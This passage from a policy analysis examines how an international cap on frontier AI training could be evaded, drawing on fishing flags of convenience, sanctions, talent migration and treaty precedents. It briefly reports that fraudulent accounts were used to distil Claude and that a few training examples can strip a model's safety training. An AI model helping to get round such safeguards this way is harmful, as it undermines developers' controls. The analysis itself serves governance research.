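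ICCAT's scientists attributed the decline in unreported catch partly to a reduction in the number of illegal boats and partly to better reporting by countries whose vessels had been fishing unreported. Better reporting does not itself reduce the number of fish caught. But the total bigeye catch also fell, from about 130,000 tonnes in 1994 to 75,500 in 2002, so better reporting cannot be the whole explanation. A shrinking stock may have contributed to the fall, and the scientists feared that they had underestimated the unreported catch.

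Vessels may also have moved to other oceans. Lack cites an estimate of 130,000 tonnes of unreported high-seas tuna in the Indian Ocean in 2004. This suggests that displaced vessels could have fished there without reporting their catch, but a figure for one year cannot show that any came from the Atlantic. Trade records did not settle the question either, because ICCAT's scientists found it hard to tell from Japanese data which ocean the bigeye came from. Lack concluded that it was unclear whether trade bans had reduced illegal fishing overall or only moved it to other flags and ports.

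The bans led Panama and Honduras to join ICCAT and other countries to cooperate more, but it is less certain that they helped the fish. ICCAT's members also set their own catch limits too high, a problem that even perfect control of outsiders would not have solved. Analysis by ICCAT's scientists indicated that eastern Atlantic bluefin could not sustain catches of 26,000 tonnes or more in the long term, but ICCAT set a limit of 32,000 tonnes a year for 2003 to 2006.

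### Antarctic toothfish and the search for a port

Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, is valuable enough to attract illegal vessels to the Southern Ocean. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages the fishery, told the FAO that unreported fishing had accounted for as much as 98 per cent of the catch at some point in the previous five years, and that vessels from ten open registries fished in its area.

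CCAMLR estimated the illegal catch in its waters at more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996/97 season. By 2005/06 the estimate had fallen to 3,080 tonnes, although illegal fishing was increasing in some parts of the area. In 2005 CCAMLR thought better enforcement might partly explain the decline, but so might errors in its estimates and a general fall in toothfish catches.

Its main innovation was the catch document, introduced in 2000, which tracks fish from capture through landing, transfer between ships, export and import. ICCAT's documents at the time covered only fish traded internationally, not fish eaten in the country that landed them, and vessels could avoid the documents by transferring their catch at sea. Lack judges that documents covering only trade had failed to prevent illegal fishing.

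The catch documentation scheme for toothfish also had gaps. In 2006, importers in Colombia, Mexico, Hong Kong and the Philippines were not applying it, and neither were ports in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. A vessel that fished illegally could still sell its catch by sailing further.

CCAMLR also kept a blacklist of vessels, and members were supposed to deny them port services, supplies and new flags. But CCAMLR decides by consensus, so a member could veto the listing of its own vessel despite strong evidence. Conservation groups reported problems of this kind in 2006. Blacklists also work poorly if a vessel can change its identity. The usual remedy is an International Maritime Organization number, which stays with the hull when the name, owner or flag changes.

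Two treaties were meant to make flag states control their fishing vessels more closely. Under the FAO Compliance Agreement of 1993, a vessel needs its flag state's authorisation to fish on the high seas, and the state must keep it from undermining conservation rules. The agreement also limits when a state may authorise a vessel that broke those rules and recently lost another state's authorisation as a result. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 goes further by reserving access to a regulated fishery for states that join the regional body or agree to apply its rules, and by letting inspectors from one party board another party's vessels. An owner can avoid both treaties by choosing a flag state that has accepted neither.

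Ports are harder to avoid, because a vessel needs fuel and somewhere to unload. Five members of the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission refused in turn to let one non-member vessel land its fish. From May 2007, the commission closed its members' ports to frozen fish from foreign vessels unless the flag state confirmed that the catch was legal. Such rules were still unusual, and a 2006 review of ten regional bodies found only one whose port rules met all of the FAO's recommended standards. A binding agreement on port measures took effect in 2016, but it too applies only to states that have joined it.

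### Merchant ships and port inspections

Merchant shipowners use flags of convenience much more than fishing companies do. The FAO found that open registries had about 8 per cent of the world's fishing vessels. The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.

Governments have raised standards on many of these ships by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports, a practice called port state control. European states agreed on a common system in the Paris Memorandum of 1982, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. Asian and Pacific states followed with the Tokyo Memorandum in 1993. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. They also rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships under poorly ranked flags more often.

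A ship earns nothing while detained, so a flag with a bad record can cost more than it saves. This gave registries a commercial reason to turn away dangerous ships, and some of the largest open registries now rank well. Petrossian and colleagues credit the Paris and Tokyo arrangements with dramatic improvements in safety, though they did not measure the effect themselves. Fishing companies seem less concerned about a flag's record, since the flags they favoured had poor inspection records.

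The system depends on ships having to use ports that inspect them. Many of the tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in breach of Western sanctions sail between countries that do not enforce them. When Western governments pressed the established registries to expel these ships, owners moved them to small registries, such as those of Gabon, the Comoros and Gambia, that had little experience of supervising tankers. Some of the small registries then expelled the ships too.

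Other tankers now use registries that do not exist, with certificates that fraudsters sell in the name of a country whose government knows nothing about them. In December 2025, American forces seized the tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been falsely flying its flag. A false flag offers little protection at sea, because any country's warship may board a vessel it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. A real flag from a powerful state should offer more. The tanker *Bella 1* took a new name and joined Russia's register while American forces were pursuing it that winter. The United States seized it anyway in January 2026, at the risk of a confrontation with Russia.

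### What an AI developer cannot easily replace

An AI developer can register a company abroad about as easily as a fishing company can. A cap that applied only to companies with a legal seat in a member state would have the same weakness as a fishing quota that depends on a vessel's flag. Some governments deal with this weakness by punishing their own nationals for fishing illegally under a foreign flag.

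The tuna vessels could change their flag in a day, but they could not replace Japan as a market. A developer that re-registers in a state outside the agreement would have similar trouble replacing its chip suppliers, its paying customers and any cloud company with a large enough cluster. If members controlled most of these, they could refuse to deal with the developer wherever it was registered. They would need to act together, as the United States did when it closed its market to the banned vessels before they had used it.

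ICCAT's list of permitted vessels is a precedent for selling chips only to operators that accept inspections. A blacklist would be weaker, because a developer could set up a new company faster than members could investigate the old one. A list of permitted data centres would have to identify the site, the chips and the people who ultimately own them, much as a ship's permanent number identifies the hull.

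Training records would need to start with the training run, just as toothfish catch documents start with the catch. Checks made only at the point of sale would miss models that developers kept for their own use, just as ICCAT's export documents missed fish eaten in the country that caught them.

The comparison with fishing vessels is weakest after the chips have arrived. Governments get repeated chances to stop a fishing vessel because it has to keep returning to port or meeting supply ships, but chips keep working after delivery. If a developer's own government wanted the model, the developer could then operate almost entirely among states that do not enforce the rules, as a sanctioned tanker does.

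For Honduras, a registry of 269 fishing vessels was worth less than good relations with ICCAT's members, but a haven that wanted frontier AI for its own power would lose far more by giving it up. Trade pressure also worked slowly on the tuna fleets. Honduras cleared its registry about three years after the first ban began, long enough for a developer to finish several training runs.

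## Developers, researchers and know-how that cross borders

An AI developer that moves its legal seat to a state outside the agreement has to take its code, engineers and investors along, or leave them where its old government can still reach them. A fishing company, by contrast, can change a vessel's flag and keep the same hull, crew and nets. Researchers and knowledge can also leave without the company, and without any chips being shipped.

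### What it takes to move a company

To move a developer abroad, its owners usually set up a parent company in the new country and swap their old shares for shares in it. The code, patents and model weights still belong to the old company. If the new parent buys them, the old country will usually tax the gain. For a developer whose intellectual property is worth $50 billion, a 20 per cent tax could cost up to $10 billion before it earned anything abroad. To discourage moves that happen only on paper, American tax law generally still treats the new foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders end up with at least 80 per cent of it, unless it does substantial business in its new country.

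A young company with few assets can move much more cheaply. The best-documented case is Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it became a Singapore company in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that American restrictions may have motivated the move. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and a Singaporean company might find it easier to get Nvidia's best chips.

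In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). China began a review in January, reportedly barred the two co-founders from leaving the country, and in April ordered the companies to undo the deal. By then Manus's employees had joined Meta and its backers had received their money, but the companies still separated. In August Manus told users it would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale, as AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports. By September it was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

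China acted against the sale rather than the earlier move to Singapore, and its power over the founders probably helped. A member of an AI agreement might have similar power over a developer that had already left, as long as the people or assets that mattered were still within its reach. Manus is an imperfect comparison for a frontier developer because it built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to replace when it moved.

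China has since tightened its rules. Reed Smith (2026) describes a regulation, in force since July, that puts the whole process of outbound investment under state supervision. The cabinet can review transfers of assets abroad and order investors to sell their shares, according to The Jerusalem Post. Such rules can also drive companies away earlier. DIGITIMES described an exodus of start-ups to Singapore and the United States, and Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the beginning, which means that counts of departing companies would miss them.

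### Threats to leave Europe and California

Established developers have threatened to leave over regulation more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company has since opened several European offices. Meta withheld some downloadable models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation, but kept its business there.

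OpenAI warned in 2024 that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

This record is weak evidence of what developers would do under a cap on training, which would forbid the work itself. The European and Californian laws let developers continue training, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells in the EU, so moving their head offices would have gained them little.

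### How much depends on a few people

Some knowledge of how to train a model never appears in papers or code. Engineers learn from experience which settings will ruin a training run and how to rescue a failing one. Researchers call this knowledge tacit, and it spreads mainly when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence from other industries that firms gain technology by hiring engineers from better-informed rivals, and that restrictions on changing jobs affect how much technology firms can absorb.

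The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the strict agreement described earlier, worries that even a few emigrants could give a non-member's programme "disproportionate capability". Frontier teams are small. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model credits about 200 people, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States alone. National totals are therefore a poor guide to who could carry out a covered training run.

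Early computer weather forecasting shows how much one researcher's move to another country can matter. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes a field in which a small group of researchers determined the pace of progress, and cites the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby's move from the United States to Sweden. In 1954 Sweden began the first routine computer forecasts, some months before the United States. But Rossby wasn't escaping a ban, and Sweden had built a suitable computer. An AI researcher who moved to a state without a large computing cluster could contribute much less.

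DeepSeek shows that developers outside an agreement do not necessarily need emigrants from member states. The same paper describes the company's staff as entirely domestic, many with no academic experience abroad.

### Where AI researchers are moving

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent fall in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI, so about half of the decline came in that one year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it (Fortune, 2026), so the decline reflects fewer arrivals and does not show an exodus. The institute's data on authors and inventors also leave out those in China, so they are a poor guide to how many have moved there.

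BCG (2026) found that international moves by people with doctorates, across all fields, fell by 19 per cent in a year, and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe.

Visa rules affect where companies put work as well as where people live. In September 2025 the United States announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020) that multinational companies responded to a 2004 cut to the same programme by hiring more people at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in Canada, India and China.

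High pay could draw AI researchers to states outside the agreement or keep them in member states. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and a wealthy haven could match those sums for a small team. The MIRI team proposes that members fund jobs in safer research for former frontier developers, which would make these developers more expensive to hire away.

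China is trying to keep its experts by restricting their travel. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad. Order No. 841, in force since 15 September, lets the government stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers, stress that a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough to justify an exit ban, but they advise companies to check the rules before moving a core team abroad and before employees join a foreign competitor.

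Controls of this kind are hard to reconcile with freedom of movement in democracies. They may also fail to stop the people who matter most from moving. Li, a regional analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to do so. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious Chinese specialists may leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

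### What happened to stem cell research

Researchers have measured how scientists reacted to American limits on embryonic stem cell research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Work on new lines stayed legal with private or state money. Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England that year, and many people expected others to follow.

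*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates from publication and citation records what American researchers would have produced without the policy. Their actual output was 35 to 40 per cent lower, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The gap then narrowed because of researchers at elite American institutions and those who worked with foreign partners.

The study did not count emigrants, but the recovery makes a large and lasting exodus unlikely. Scientists found other funding or shared the work with colleagues abroad. An AI cap could create more pressure to emigrate, because neither private money nor a change of university would make a covered run legal at home. Researchers would still be tempted to collaborate with colleagues abroad, so some draft agreements forbid members' citizens from assisting restricted research there.

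### What an outsider can copy

Know-how can also spread without anyone moving. The four main routes differ in how much work they save.

| Route | What the outsider gets | What it still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The recipe | Engineers, data, chips and a full training run |
| Training on another model's outputs | Examples that teach particular skills | A base model, some further training and access to the stronger model |
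| Open-weight release | A finished model that anyone can download | Chips to run it and any improvements |
| Stolen weights | A finished model, perhaps the leader's best | The same, plus software suited to the model |

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. In the January 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek compared this with large-scale reinforcement learning, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. The copy trained on examples from R1 scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent. To use distillation, a developer outside the agreement needs only access to the stronger model, which many developers sell to anyone with an account.

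Suspicious customers blocked by a seller can return under other names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed their users' requests to Claude, according to an article relaying a Bloomberg report.

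Downloadable weights save an outsider much of the work of developing a model, and nobody can recall them once they are released. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, which leaked to the public internet in 2023 soon after Meta offered it to approved researchers. An outsider can adapt such a model cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Raising a model's general ability to a new frontier takes far more resources.

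The gap between open and closed models is short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind. Stanford HAI found that the top American model led the top Chinese model by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. These comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any lead that developers have in unreleased ones.

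### Whether restrictions send users elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would move users to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and countries without their own data centres would depend more on foreign ones.

Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, but that concerns hardware rather than access to models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has grown to more than two million public models, but this happened while open release was mostly legal. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people break such bans, but not how many would have used a laxer provider if there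 had been no ban.

Italy provides a better test, because its data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered, and the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. This supports the claim that users quickly evade a restriction, though many may have gone back to ChatGPT instead of choosing a provider with weaker rules.

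A cap on covered runs would not have the same effect at first, because members' existing models would stay available. Users would have a reason to switch once a non-member offered a better model, and their payments would then help fund its next training run.

### Separating leakage from ordinary diffusion

Most of this spread of knowledge is not leakage, because it would happen without an agreement. DeepSeek published R1 when no agreement existed, and researchers have long moved between countries. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) gives a rough baseline for the movement of people, based on science and engineering doctorates awarded between 1980 and 2019. If 30 frontier engineers a year would have left member states anyway and 80 leave under the cap, leakage accounts for 50 of them, though the other 30 may help a haven just as much.

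A study could estimate how many engineers left the country because of the agreement's cap by comparing departures among those whose projects it stopped with departures among colleagues on permitted work, before and after the cap took effect. The clearest sign of know-how leaking would be a developer releasing a model's weights or methods because it could no longer use them at home.

### When the leaders stop

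An agreement could also slow outsiders by leaving them less to copy. If members' developers stopped advancing, outsiders would have no newer models to distil and no newer methods to read about. Suppose an outsider is six months behind the leader and normally keeps pace by copying. A cap stops the leader 12 months before it would have reached a certain dangerous capability. At its usual pace, the outsider would reach that capability in 18 months, six months later than the leader would have without the cap. If the outsider instead catches up with the leader's last model in six months, but then moves at half speed because it has nobody to follow, it needs 30 months. The agreement then delays the capability by 18 months instead of six.

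Nobody knows how fast an outsider working alone would advance. It would clearly make some progress, since DeepSeek developed several of its own training methods and described them in papers that American developers could read. The MIRI team thinks that research in non-member states could, at the extreme, cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though only after many years.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders despite growing secrecy in the field. Companies working without outside partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though they co-wrote others. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, according to an AlgeriaTech summary of the institute's report. But the Chinese developers could still use the leaders' models, study what those models could do and learn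 from other open releases, so their experience does not show what would happen if the leaders also stopped improving.

Emigration could undo much of the slowdown. In the example, if a few of the leader's former engineers raised the outsider's pace from half to three quarters of its usual level, the outsider would arrive after 22 months, and the delay would shrink from 18 months to 10.

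## Treaty clauses that reach nationals, subsidiaries and capital abroad

Although member states cannot make rules for a haven that has not accepted the treaty, they can agree to control their own citizens, companies, money and exports wherever these go. For example, an engineer who moves to a haven usually remains a citizen of the member state she left, at least for a while, so that state can still make rules for her.

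A treaty clause that reaches nationals, subsidiaries or capital abroad is an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids or penalises evading the treaty through other places, persons or companies. No AI agreement in force contains one, so the precedents come from other treaties and from American law.

| Clause | Precedent | What it follows | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law for nationals | Chemical Weapons Convention | Citizens | A new citizenship |
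| Prosecution of bribery abroad | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Citizens and companies | A home state that rarely prosecutes |
| Ban on assistance | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Money, training, supplies | Help that is hard to define or notice |
| Duties on parent companies | American sanctions on Iran | Subsidiaries | A stake too small for control |
| Limits on outbound investment | American rules on Chinese AI and chips | Capital | Funds in third states |
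| Control of re-exports | American export rules | Goods and technology | Front companies |

### Criminal law that follows a citizen

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the clearest text. Article VII requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. Each member must also extend its criminal law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons" of its nationality. A chemist from a member state who makes nerve agent for a non-member therefore commits a crime under his own country's law, even if his employer is the non-member's government. The convention does not require members to extend their criminal law to what their companies do abroad.

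Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been slow to pass the necessary laws. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, tracks them in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). By July 2025, 132 of the 193 members had reported that their criminal law covered nationals abroad, up from 122 in 2013. Nine more reported partial coverage. The other 52 had reported no such rule, 28 years after the convention took effect. These figures come from governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 members with no reported legislation at all answered the latest request for an update.

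A state may be unable to enforce even a good law against one of its nationals abroad until that person returns. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq chemicals for mustard gas in the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. He fled in 1989 to Iraq, where the government protected him and Dutch authorities could do little. He returned to the Netherlands when Iraq was invaded in 2003, and a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005.

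### How often governments prosecute bribery abroad

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in force since 1999, has a much longer record of enforcement. Members must punish people and companies that bribe foreign officials, including officials of non-members. Article 4 requires a member that can already try its nationals for crimes committed abroad to use that power against bribery.

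By the end of 2024, members had imposed criminal sanctions on at least 752 people and 315 companies, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 members had never reported a sanction of any kind. New sanctions on people fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 afterwards, which is roughly one person per member every two years. Nobody knows how many bribes went unpunished, so these figures cannot show what share of offenders governments catch.

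Governments with the legal power to prosecute conduct abroad do not always use it. Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reports that Belgium removed barriers to prosecuting corruption abroad but convicted only five people and sanctioned no companies after its 2013 review. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids governments to let economic interests or relations with another state influence a case, but Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2006 after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The United States paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law in early 2025. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* reports that cases fell that year, though the Justice Department indicated that it would continue to bring them under new guidelines.

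Companies are easier to reach than people. In March 2012, BizJet, an American aircraft-maintenance firm, agreed to pay $11.8 million over bribes in Latin America. The Justice Department announced charges against its former sales manager, Jald Jensen, in April 2013. The authorities found and arrested him in Panama only in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty that October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). An AI developer could finish many training runs in the 13 years between the charges and the arrest.

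The convention may also have caused leakage. The encyclopedia article *OECD Anti Bribery Convention* cites a 2021 study which found that the convention may have increased bribery by firms from non-member countries. Perhaps these firms pay the bribes that members' firms no longer dare to pay. A clause that covers members' nationals abroad cannot prevent this, because the people who take over the business are not members' nationals.

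The OECD's reviews may be its most useful model for an AI agreement. Other governments evaluate how each member enforces the convention, the evaluated member cannot veto the findings, and the OECD publishes every report. An AI agreement could use the same kind of review to expose a member that ignored its citizens' frontier AI work in a state outside the agreement.

### Spain and the owners of toothfish vessels

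Spain has used its power over its nationals against the owners of foreign-flagged fishing vessels. Since 2010, EU law has forbidden citizens of member states to engage in or support illegal fishing under any flag. In December 2014, Spain strengthened its fisheries law so that the government could penalise Spaniards involved in such fishing.

In January 2015, a New Zealand navy patrol found the *Kunlun*, the *Songhua* and the *Yongding* fishing for toothfish in the Southern Ocean, apparently under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Spanish inspectors then searched company offices in Galicia for evidence of who controlled the ships and profited from them. In 2016, Spain's fisheries ministry fined people and companies linked to the Galician firm Vidal Armadores about €17.8 million.

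The criminal case failed in December 2016, when Spain's Supreme Court held that Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over the alleged illegal fishing, which had taken place in international waters from ships under foreign flags. The ruling did not affect the fines, because the ministry had imposed them under the fisheries law and needed no criminal conviction.

It is hard to say how much the fines reduced illegal fishing, because by early 2016 Cape Verde and Senegal had detained the three ships, and import bans and port controls had already made illegal fish harder to sell. But Spain showed that a government can find and penalise the owners of foreign-flagged ships when those owners have their offices and money in its own country.

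The court ruling points to a gap that the text of an AI agreement would need to close. Spanish law normally lets courts try a citizen for an act abroad only if the act is also a crime where it happened, unless a treaty removes that condition. Many countries have a similar rule. A covered run would be legal in a haven, so if the agreement left the condition in place, members with such a rule could not prosecute their citizens for runs there. Members could remove the condition and also provide for administrative fines, which need less proof than a criminal conviction.

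### Bans on helping others

A ban on assistance applies to people who never take part in the forbidden activity. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make nuclear weapons. The text places no such ban on its other members, although they too must attach safeguards to nuclear exports. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention is broader because it forbids every member to help anyone, inside or outside the convention, with a prohibited activity. UN Resolution 1540 later required all states to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear and chemical weapons.

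The closest precedent in the chip industry is a US rule, in force since October 2022, that requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before they support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved. The Dutch equipment maker ASML promptly told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and several Chinese chip companies lost American staff.

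Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule appeared, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. Although the rule removed some expertise quickly, it could not constrain someone who already had a career in China and was willing to give up his American citizenship.

### Parent companies and investors

Ordering a parent company to control its foreign subsidiary can fail even when the parent owns most of the shares. In 1965 the United States told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers for export to China. Fruehauf owned about two thirds of the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's French directors went to court. The judges appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary, which then delivered the trailers.

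American sanctions on Iran avoid part of this problem by penalising the parent company at home. Since 2012, an American company has risked civil penalties if a foreign company it owns or controls does business with Iran that would be illegal for the parent. The host country can still order the subsidiary to trade, but the parent then has a strong reason to sell it.

The US Treasury's limits on outbound investment in Chinese AI and chips, which took effect on 2 January 2025, apply the same idea to money. As first issued, they forbid Americans to invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Americans must notify the Treasury of investments in companies that train models with more than 10²³ operations. The rules also forbid investment in the design and production of advanced chips.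 An American parent must take all reasonable steps to prevent foreign companies under its control from making a forbidden investment, and control usually means more than half of the votes.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to other countries, including Russia and Iran. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new rules.

These rules would need changes before they could support an AI agreement. If members capped training at 10²⁴ operations, a laboratory that trained at five times the cap would still fall below the threshold for the ordinary American ban, and investors would only have to report their stakes. The rules also cover only named countries, but a haven could be any non-member, including a friendly one, so an agreement would do better to apply the ban wherever a covered run takes place. Purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt,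 so a listed developer would still have access to members' savings.

The definitions have already caused disputes. In 2025 the Treasury reportedly questioned the American fund Benchmark about its investment in Manus, the start-up that later moved to Singapore. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus built its agent on other companies' models.

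### Goods made with members' technology

American export rules can still apply to a product after it has passed through several owners. A buyer in Malaysia who resells a controlled American chip needs a licence if the original seller would have needed one to sell to that customer. The rules also cover some foreign products in which controlled American parts make up enough of the value, usually more than a quarter, and some that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access uses similar powers over chips abroad.

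The United States used these powers against Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. TSMC later made large numbers of processors for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and at least some of them reached Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, after analysts found a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei product. The rule worked on a manufacturer that wanted to keep its American equipment, but only when the manufacturer knew who the real customer was.

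Under an AI agreement, every supplier state could adopt the same rule, so a buyer could not avoid it by buying a product with fewer American parts.

### What the draft superintelligence treaty would require

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which aims to prevent anyone, member or not, from building artificial superintelligence, combines several of these clauses.

Article I obliges members to prevent this development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Their duty is weaker for development in non-member states, where they must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" that other members take to stop it. A member could therefore comply by doing nothing while others imposed sanctions. The article also says that only members may own and operate chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Non-members would not be bound by that rule, so its effect would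 depend on whether members could keep the chips from them.

Under Article VI, a technical body created by Article III would authorise and track all sales of AI chips by members. It would normally approve sales among members and refuse sales to non-members. Sales of chip-making equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The rule is stricter for equipment because a state could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. A member that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

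The refusal of sales to non-members is a presumption, so the technical body could make exceptions. Article VI also lets non-members rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor the work. Such rentals might reduce leakage, since they give outsiders a legal source of computing power for permitted work and let members see how outsiders use it. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid these rentals if necessary.

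Article V contains the most explicit clause against evasion. It requires members to place every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Members may not split up clusters, hide them or reassign chips to avoid the limit. They also may not move smaller, unmonitored groups of chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which members must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. The article would also forbid members to assist banned research, and the draft's examples of assistance include "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" and supplying chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction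 hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for stopping the part it controls.

Article VIII can be read as banning citizens of member states from funding, staffing or teaching such research anywhere in the world. The draft's purpose supports that reading, but its wording does not settle the matter. The ban on assistance applies to the member states themselves. The duty to prevent private research covers "any entity within its jurisdiction", which might include a citizen abroad or might mean only people on the state's territory. A defendant would argue for the narrower meaning, much as the toothfish owners successfully disputed Spanish jurisdiction. A sentence modelled on Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but also covering companies, would remove the doubt.

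The draft also provides for coercive action against non-members, from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

### A new passport, a foreign fund and a minority stake

Suppose a laboratory in a haven is preparing a covered run. An engineer from a member state wants to join it, a pension fund from a member state may end up financing it, and a cloud company from a member state owns 40 per cent of the data centre it will use.

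Under a clause based on nationality, an engineer commits an offence if she is still a citizen of a member state when she starts work in a state outside the agreement. Taking a second nationality doesn't change this, but if she gives up her old one before she starts, the clause no longer covers her later work. Her former government could still punish what she did before then, such as recruiting colleagues or copying code. It could also treat controlled technical information as an export that needs a licence whoever carries it, though it would be hard to prove which knowledge came from her old job. Members could require frontier staff to accept a waiting period before they work for a foreign developer, but enforcing it would depend on those staff having assets or travelling within the members' reach.

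Members could also sanction her as a foreigner. Lupicinio's *International Sanctions · July 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU added six people to its chemical weapons sanctions for their links to the development of the poison epibatidine. Such listings typically freeze assets and ban travel. They don't require extradition, but they would matter little to someone who planned to stay in the haven and had moved her savings there.

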